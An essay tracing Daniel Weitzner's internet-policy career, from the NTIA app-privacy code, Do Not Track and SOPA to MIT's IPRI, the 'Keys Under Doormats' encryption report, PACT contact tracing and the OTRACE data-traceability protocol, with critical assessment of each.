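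Suppose an app for runners uploads its users' precise location and contact lists, and shares their location with an advertising network. Under the code, the developer shows users a short notice, on a single screen if practicable, covering eight kinds of data and eight kinds of recipient. This app's notice would state that it collects location and contacts and shares data with ad networks. The developer doesn't have to mention a hosting company whose contract restricts it to serving the app. Location wouldn't count as "collected" if it never left the phone. The code encourages developers to show the notice before installation but doesn't require it.

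The FTC can pursue the developer for deception if it has adopted the code and leaves the ad network out of its disclosures. Next TV's *Online Publishers Endorse NTIA Mobile App Code* pointed out that the FTC can't use the code against a rival that has never adopted it, even if the rival's practices are the same. The code covers only disclosure, so a developer who signs can keep collecting all the data it did before.

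Participants in the final meeting disagreed about what they had done, according to an account reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *NTIA Process Yields Privacy Code Seen As Unfinished Product*. The app developers' association listed the ACLU, EFF and CDT among the supporters. The Direct Marketing Association said the code wasn't final. The Consumer Federation of America complained that several people from the same company could vote, and that an app could share data with an advertising or social network owned by the same company without disclosing it. Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson said the process "simply has not worked".

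NTIA's head, Lawrence Strickling, called the result a "seminal milestone". Verizon's *How the NTIA convened a multi-stakeholder group* defended the approach because legislation could not keep up with technology. Weitzner also argued this, but the app talks support it only modestly. Although a year is quick for federal rulemaking, the group had spent it on a notice, which NTIA chose because the subject was manageable, and still had disputes to settle after testing.

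### The walkout and the missing law

The talks on facial recognition went worse. In June 2015, after 16 months, nine privacy and consumer organisations withdrew, including EFF and CDT, the two advocacy groups where Weitzner had worked. In their joint statement, Bedoya, Brookman and Chester (2015) and the other signatories objected to the position that companies never need permission to identify people by their faces.

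Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University said that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he accused the trade associations of defending a weaker standard than their own members practised, and called what remained an "industry" process. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued more broadly for the Consumer Federation of America that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might restrict their business.

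NTIA replied that the talks had made good progress, with substantial contributions from privacy advocates, and would continue. In a news report that Consumer Watchdog (2015) reposted, the trade association NetChoice still saw room for consensus on notice, data security and control over sharing with outsiders. It did not list the issue the groups had left the talks over, which was requiring permission before a company identifies someone. The remaining participants finished a set of voluntary recommendations in June 2016.

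Neither reply answered Grant's point about incentives. The 2010 paper had called for back-stops against this problem, and the administration had tried to provide one a few months before the walkout, when it released a draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act on 27 February 2015. According to Loeb & Loeb (2015), the FTC could have sought penalties of up to $25 million, but state attorneys general could only have asked courts to stop a practice, and individuals could not have sued under the act. Companies that followed an FTC-approved code would have had a safe harbour.

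Privacy groups thought the draft had too many loopholes, while industry groups thought it would burden every company that handled consumer data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry, privacy groups at odds in opposition to Obama's consumer data plan*. The FTC, which would have had to enforce the bill, said the draft lacked "strong and enforceable" protection, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The law firm Wiley, in *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*, called the bill "almost certainly a non-starter", and Congress never passed it.

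Later privacy bills also failed. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it, and a successor stalled in 2024. At the start of 2026 the United States still had no general consumer privacy statute. About twenty states had passed their own, beginning with California in 2018, and the FTC still relied largely on its long-standing power to act against unfair and deceptive practices.

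### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, a browser signal telling each website that its user did not want to be tracked, was meant to give individuals some control without waiting for Congress. In *Testimony of Associate Administrator Daniel Weitzner on Do Not Track Legislation*, delivered to a House subcommittee in December 2010, Weitzner said the signal itself was manageable, but it was harder to get advertisers, websites and users to agree on what a site must stop doing when it received one. He recommended a voluntary agreement that the FTC could enforce. He also cited *Reno v. ACLU* and said government "properly avoids" regulation where tools already protect people's choices, applying to advertising an argument he had once made about indecency.

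A parent's filter works whether or not the publisher cooperates. Do Not Track, like P3P, relied on websites to keep their word, and this difference weakens the analogy.

On the day the Bill of Rights came out, the White House's *We Can't Wait* announced that companies delivering nearly 90 percent of behavioural advertising, including Google and Microsoft, would voluntarily honour users' choices not to be tracked. But the parties could not agree on what the signal meant. Later in 2012 Microsoft turned it on by default in a new browser, and the advertising industry's alliance refused to treat a default as a user's choice. The alliance left W3C's talks in 2013, and W3C closed the working group in January 2019 without a finished standard.

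### The OECD principles and the SOPA copyright bill

The administration promoted the same method abroad. In June 2011 a meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, issued a communiqué on internet policy. It recommended that governments protect the free flow of information and the internet's open design, make policy with companies and civil society, encourage voluntary codes of conduct, and limit the liability of intermediaries, such as internet providers and hosting companies, for what their users do.

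The OECD's civil society advisory council refused to endorse the June text, mainly because its passages on copyright encouraged intermediaries to help with enforcement. The groups feared that providers would start filtering traffic or cutting off users without a court's involvement, which would undo much of the benefit of limited liability. On this view, voluntary codes between companies can restrict speech that a government would have trouble restricting by law.

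On 13 December 2011 the OECD's council adopted a formal recommendation that reduced the principles to fourteen short statements, including limited liability for intermediaries and "appropriate priority" for enforcement. Members were to take account of them in making internet policy, but OECD recommendations are not legally binding. Because 34 member governments had to agree to the principles, the National Academy biography gives Weitzner too much credit by making him responsible for these as well. The White House's *Plan to Protect Privacy in the Internet Age* stated only that the president's cyberspace strategy had "influenced" them.

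The conflict over copyright enforcement reached Congress that winter with the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). As introduced, it would have let the government obtain court orders requiring internet providers to block the domain names of foreign piracy sites. On 14 January 2012 the White House responded to public petitions against the bill, saying it would not support legislation that reduced freedom of expression or increased cybersecurity risks. It warned against tampering with the domain name system but still wanted a new law against foreign piracy. Congressional leaders shelved SOPA and its Senate counterpart six days later, after Wikipedia and thousands of other sites had blacked out their pages in protest.

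Chopra signed the White House response with Victoria Espinel, the intellectual property coordinator, and Howard Schmidt, the cybersecurity coordinator. Weitzner may well have worked on it, since copyright was part of his job and Chopra was his superior, but the signatures alone don't show what he contributed.

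## Building an internet policy programme at MIT: encryption, contact tracing and AI

### The Hewlett grant and the start of IPRI

Weitzner returned to MIT in 2012. In a talk there on 12 March 2015, he used SOPA to explain why internet policy needed a research programme. Eighty-three internet engineers had signed a letter warning that interference with the domain name system could be disastrous, but he said they were relying on intuition. According to MIT News, he complained that "there was no science presented, no formal model" of how the system interacted with the rest of the internet.

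MIT launched three cybersecurity programmes. One aimed to make computer systems harder to hack, and another studied how organisations and their employees cause breaches. Weitzner directed the third, the Cybersecurity Policy Initiative, which was to produce measurements and models for policymakers. In The Hill's *MIT wants to set drone cybersecurity policy*, he described the field as having "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science".

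The Hewlett Foundation funded the policy programme with a $15 million grant, and gave Stanford and Berkeley the same amount for their own programmes. The foundation's record of the MIT grant, *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, lists an award date of 20 November 2014 and a term of 60 months. Schaffhauser (2014) had reported the grants two days earlier in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy*.

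MIT's *About the Initiatives*, a page from the launch website, calls the programme the Cybersecurity and Internet Policy Initiative. By May 2017 it had become the Internet Policy Research Initiative (IPRI) and was funding projects itself. That month, MIT News' *New funding enables work on Internet policy and cybersecurity for key infrastructure* announced $1.5 million for early-stage projects. A biography on the website of Ethyca, a privacy software company, dates Weitzner's directorship from 2012, although the grant and the launch came two to three years later.

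According to MIT's catalogue entry *Internet Policy Research Initiative*, IPRI studies cybersecurity, privacy, networks, critical infrastructure, people's experience of the internet, and how machines can explain their decisions. Slides by Weitzner (2020) list Abelson, Berners-Lee and the network architect David Clark among its leaders. In one course, run with Georgetown's law school, teams of engineering and law students draft privacy legislation. MIT reports that state legislatures have asked for some of the results. IPRI also holds public and closed meetings with officials, companies and civil society groups.

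MIT CSAIL lists Weitzner as founding director of IPRI and 3Com Founders Senior Research Scientist. He also teaches internet public policy in the electrical engineering and computer science department. Outside MIT, he co-founded the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law and is its general chair, and Consumer Reports lists him on its innovation site. He joined Ethyca's board in 2025. Of these outside roles, the board seat is the closest to his research, because Ethyca sells tools for controlling how businesses use personal data and he publishes designs for the same purpose.

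### *Keys Under Doormats*

In September 2014 Apple announced that its new phone software would encrypt stored data so that not even Apple could read it without the passcode. Google announced a similar plan soon after. Messaging services were also adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys.

FBI director James Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, responded by calling for exceptional access, which would require companies to design their products so that investigators with legal authority could read encrypted data. Yates and Comey (2015) told the Senate in *Going Dark* that they wanted only to be able to use their existing surveillance powers, not to gain new ones. CALEA did not help them because it does not cover email or internet messaging.

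Weitzner and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts answered in an MIT technical report dated 6 July 2015. The Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing with Comey two days later and printed the report in its record (U.S. Senate 2015). *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues 2015), the journal version, followed that autumn. Weitzner was its corresponding author, but the fifteen describe themselves as joint authors, so no particular argument can be credited to him. Most of the others had written a similar report in 1997, when the US government was promoting key escrow, a system in which a third party keeps copies of decryption keys for the police.

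The group had no detailed government proposal to analyse, so it examined the most likely designs. A messaging app typically encrypts a message with one key, then locks that key so that only the recipient can open it. Under an escrow scheme, the app would lock a second copy of the key for an escrow agent, who could open it when the police produced a warrant.

That second copy would defeat forward secrecy, the practice of using a new key for each session and then destroying it. With forward secrecy, an intruder who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. But an escrow key has to keep working for as long as the police may want to read past messages. If intruders recorded a service's encrypted traffic for three years and then stole the escrow key, they could read all of it at once.

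Escrow would also make forgery possible. Authenticated encryption uses the same key to keep a message secret and to check that nobody has altered it. Anyone who gets the key to read a conversation can therefore also insert messages that seem to come from one of the participants. Engineers could go back to separate keys, as they used in the 1990s, but this would double the computing effort and make mistakes more likely.

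Whoever held the escrow keys would become an obvious target. Engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but the police want access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. The group cited the recent theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security had exposed the employees of many other agencies.

Its next objection was that exceptional access would make systems more complex. Telephone wiretapping involves a limited number of carriers using similar equipment, whereas exceptional access would involve hundreds of thousands of software developers around the world. Each new feature can interact with others and create a weakness, and exceptional access would be harder to test because the police would generally use it in secret.

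Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. They asked whether a British company whose app has users in China must give the Chinese police access too, and whether French or German companies would use a product whose keys were held by Americans.

Locked phones raise slightly different problems. The manufacturer could keep a key, but it would have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies and protect the key for years. Governments could have their own keys installed in phones sold in their countries, but those keys wouldn't open phones that travellers bring in, which are likely to matter in terrorism cases.

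The group also had a precedent from Greece. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers used the lawful wiretapping interface of a Vodafone Greece switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

Comey first replied that the experts might not have tried hard enough. In The Intercept's *FBI Director Comey Proposes Imaginary Solution Encryption* (2015), he conceded that they might be right but said he wasn't willing to give up. By December he had changed his argument, telling senators that "it's not a technical issue" and that companies should consider a different business model, according to The Intercept's *Comey Calls on Tech Companies Offering End-to-End Encryption to Reconsider Their Business* (2015). This was a partial concession to the critics, because a company can give the police access to its customers' messages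 if it stops offering end-to-end encryption, but those customers then lose the protection.

The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2015) made a better case with a narrower proposal. It wanted Congress to require that phones and tablets be open to search warrants, but did not seek access to messages in transit. Apple had unlocked phones for the police under its earlier software, using a method it guarded closely. The office knew of no resulting security breach, which is only moderately reassuring because a successful thief would have had good reason to keep quiet. A hacker who stole the method would still need the phone itself, and no government would hold a key. Most of the objections about messaging therefore don't apply to this plan, although the manufacturer would still have to guard its method and verify every request.

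The Carnegie Endowment's encryption working group later took a similar view in a 2019 paper. It thought access to data stored on phones was worth further discussion but warned that weakening communications networks "would create a massive target" for criminals and foreign spies (quoted in Reason, 2024).

In early 2025 news broke that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users, and American officials objected that the order could expose Americans' data. The group had predicted this jurisdictional conflict in 2015, and it arose between close allies.

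The other was Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers whose intrusions into American telecom networks became public in autumn 2024. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had taken call records, listened to some people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Susan Landau, one of the fifteen, goes further in JED's *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025), saying the hackers reached "the database of wiretap targets", which would have shown China which of its spies the United States had found.

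This is good evidence that systems built for lawful wiretapping attract foreign spies, but not that those systems let the hackers in. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had received a warning years earlier that weaknesses in telecom networks were creating a "perilous" situation, so the networks' general security was already poor. The intrusion is also weak evidence about the Manhattan plan, because a hacker in a phone company's network doesn't have the suspect's handset.

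Still, official advice changed, with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recommending end-to-end encryption wherever possible. The FBI was one of the agencies that issued that guidance, though it still wanted companies to be able to decrypt data under a court order. In September 2026, Starks reported in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* on a Senate bill that would have government and industry write voluntary security practices for carriers.

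In 2016 the report won one of EFF's Pioneer Awards, which Weitzner shared with his co-authors. His biographies list the award without mentioning that it was shared. EFF was not a neutral judge, since it had long opposed exceptional access and its co-founder John Gilmore was one of the winners.

### Contact tracing without a record of locations

In spring 2020, governments wanted to use phones to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Private Automated Contact Tracing (PACT), an MIT-led project under the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, published a design in April that used short-range Bluetooth signals. This avoided the more obvious method of collecting everyone's location, which would have created another database that attackers would want to steal. Apple and Google announced a very similar system days after PACT published its design.

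Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, share a bus for half an hour. Under the Apple and Google system, each phone broadcasts a random-looking code, changes it about every 15 minutes and stores the codes it picks up from other phones. Two days later Ana tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads the keys it used to generate its recent codes. Ben's phone regularly downloads the keys of people who have reported a positive test, uses them to regenerate those people's codes and compares these with the ones it has stored. It finds a match, uses the strength and duration of the signal to estimate whether the contact was close, and warns him.

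The server never receives a record that Ana and Ben met, or where. The changing codes also make it hard for a shop with a Bluetooth receiver to follow a customer from one visit to the next. But once Ana's keys are public, anyone who recorded her codes in several places on the same day can link those codes to each other.

PACT's design departed from information accountability. In Weitzner's 2008 tuberculosis example, investigators got the data and answered for any misuse later, whereas PACT kept the data from them. This made PACT easier to trust but gave health officials little information about where infections were spreading. Partly for that reason, Britain first tried a centralised system, which it abandoned in June 2020.

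Weitzner was one of the PACT specification's roughly twenty authors. A biography from Trusted Future, a group he advises, calls him one of the project's lead investigators, and a Harvard listing describes his part as the "policy and technology aspects". The Trusted Future biography says PACT "pioneered" the design that Apple and Google adopted, but the European DP-3T group and the developers of the TCN protocol have at least as good a claim, having published similar designs that same spring.

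The best-known evaluation comes from England and Wales, whose second app used the Apple and Google system. Wymant and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that about 16.5 million people used it regularly and that it sent about 1.7 million warnings in roughly its first three months. About 6 percent of the people warned went on to develop symptoms and test positive, a similar share to that among contacts traced by hand. From these figures, they estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 cases. Comparing neighbouring areas with different levels of use gave a higher estimate, 594,000, but people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways.

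The weak point of Bluetooth contact tracing was measuring distance. In 2020 Leith and Farrell tested phones on a tram in Dublin, where metal surfaces reflect radio signals. The Swiss and German apps' settings would have produced no warnings, although about half the pairs of phones were within two metres of each other. The Italian app's settings did no better than chance. Bluetooth was evidently good enough to be useful across a whole population, but an individual warning could easily be wrong.

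### AI policy

IPRI took up AI policy before the pandemic. Its *AI Policy* records that IPRI's first AI Policy Congress brought experts from industry and elsewhere to MIT on 15 January 2019. The OECD's expert group on AI met there over the next two days, and the OECD adopted its AI principles that May. Hosting the meeting put IPRI close to the process but does not show that it influenced the text.

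Dan Huttenlocher, Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston wrote *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance*, the main brief in a set that MIT released in late 2023. They proposed that existing regulators apply existing law to AI wherever possible. If the law governs what a human doctor may do, for example, it should also govern an AI system doing the same work. They also wanted AI providers to state the intended uses of their systems in advance, which would help courts decide whether the provider or the user was responsible when something went wrong. Weitzner has often preferred existing law to new regulators, but he did not co-write the brief.

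### Tracing data from one company to another

Weitzner set out his own view of who should answer for harm, and on what evidence, in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025), a paper about the sharing of personal data. It would cover a digital assistant that reads someone's bank records, although it is not about AI. The three presented the paper as work in progress at the ACM symposium that Weitzner chairs. The National Science Foundation and MIT's Future of Data initiative helped fund the research.

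In their example, Alice lets a budgeting app, MoneyApp, read her records at FirstBank. Under their protocol, OTRACE, she also chooses a "traceability agent", a service that tracks her data for her. Both companies send the agent a statement, called an attestation, whenever they agree to share her data, transfer it or use it. They also report what they did when she asked them to correct or delete something.

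The agent checks these statements against each other, as in double-entry bookkeeping. If FirstBank reports that MoneyApp downloaded a year of transactions and MoneyApp reports nothing, the agent detects the mismatch. This works as long as the bank is honest, which Liao and colleagues think is a fair assumption for a closely regulated business.

The check fails once the data are inside MoneyApp. If the app analyses Alice's spending to target advertisements and doesn't report it, no second company has a record that would expose the omission. Here the protocol relies on what the paper calls "covert-accountability", meaning that a company which cheats runs a higher risk of being identified and facing legal penalties. If the bank might cheat as well, Alice can check only the record of what she agreed to, and everything else depends on the law.

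These results come from analysing the design under different assumptions about who is honest. Liao and colleagues did not test it with real companies or customers.

The company that misused the data, or left the use out of its attestations, would be held responsible. Liao and colleagues think existing law is enough to enforce this. If a company had promised its customers a full record, the FTC could treat a missing attestation as deception, and states could use their own consumer protection laws. The attestations would serve as evidence of which company in a long chain had the data at each step. They would also show whose data it was, which would help a court decide who belongs in a class action.

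The strongest objection is that the law would be needed most where there is the least evidence. The protocol can't detect secret use inside a company, which is also the abuse Alice is least able to discover. The paper's account of Facebook shows how far enforcement can fall short. Data from more than 87 million profiles reached the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica while Facebook was under an FTC order requiring regular outside audits, and the auditors missed it.

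Honest companies might also struggle, because a business can't report its use of data accurately if it doesn't know where the data go. The paper cites a leaked Facebook memo estimating that fully tracking personal data inside the company would take five years and hundreds of person-years of work.

Getting companies to adopt the protocol is another difficulty. Liao and colleagues suggest a legal mandate, voluntary codes that the FTC could enforce, or fewer audits for companies that take part. Like the codes under the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, the voluntary codes wouldn't bind a company that stayed out. Fewer audits would at least give companies a reason to sign up, but regulators would then check less often on companies whose internal use of data the protocol can't verify.

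The agent is also a concentrated target of the kind *Keys Under Doormats* warned about. It wouldn't need to hold Alice's transactions, but it would know which companies had her financial, medical and driving data and what they used them for. Liao and colleagues are more concerned that a for-profit agent might put its own interests first. They suggest a legal duty of loyalty, like a doctor's or a lawyer's, and mention Consumer Reports' Permission Slip project as the sort of tool consumer groups could build. They also cite Fides, Ethyca's open-source privacy software, in passing as one of two examples of a standard format for recording consent. Weitzner joined Ethyca's board that year.
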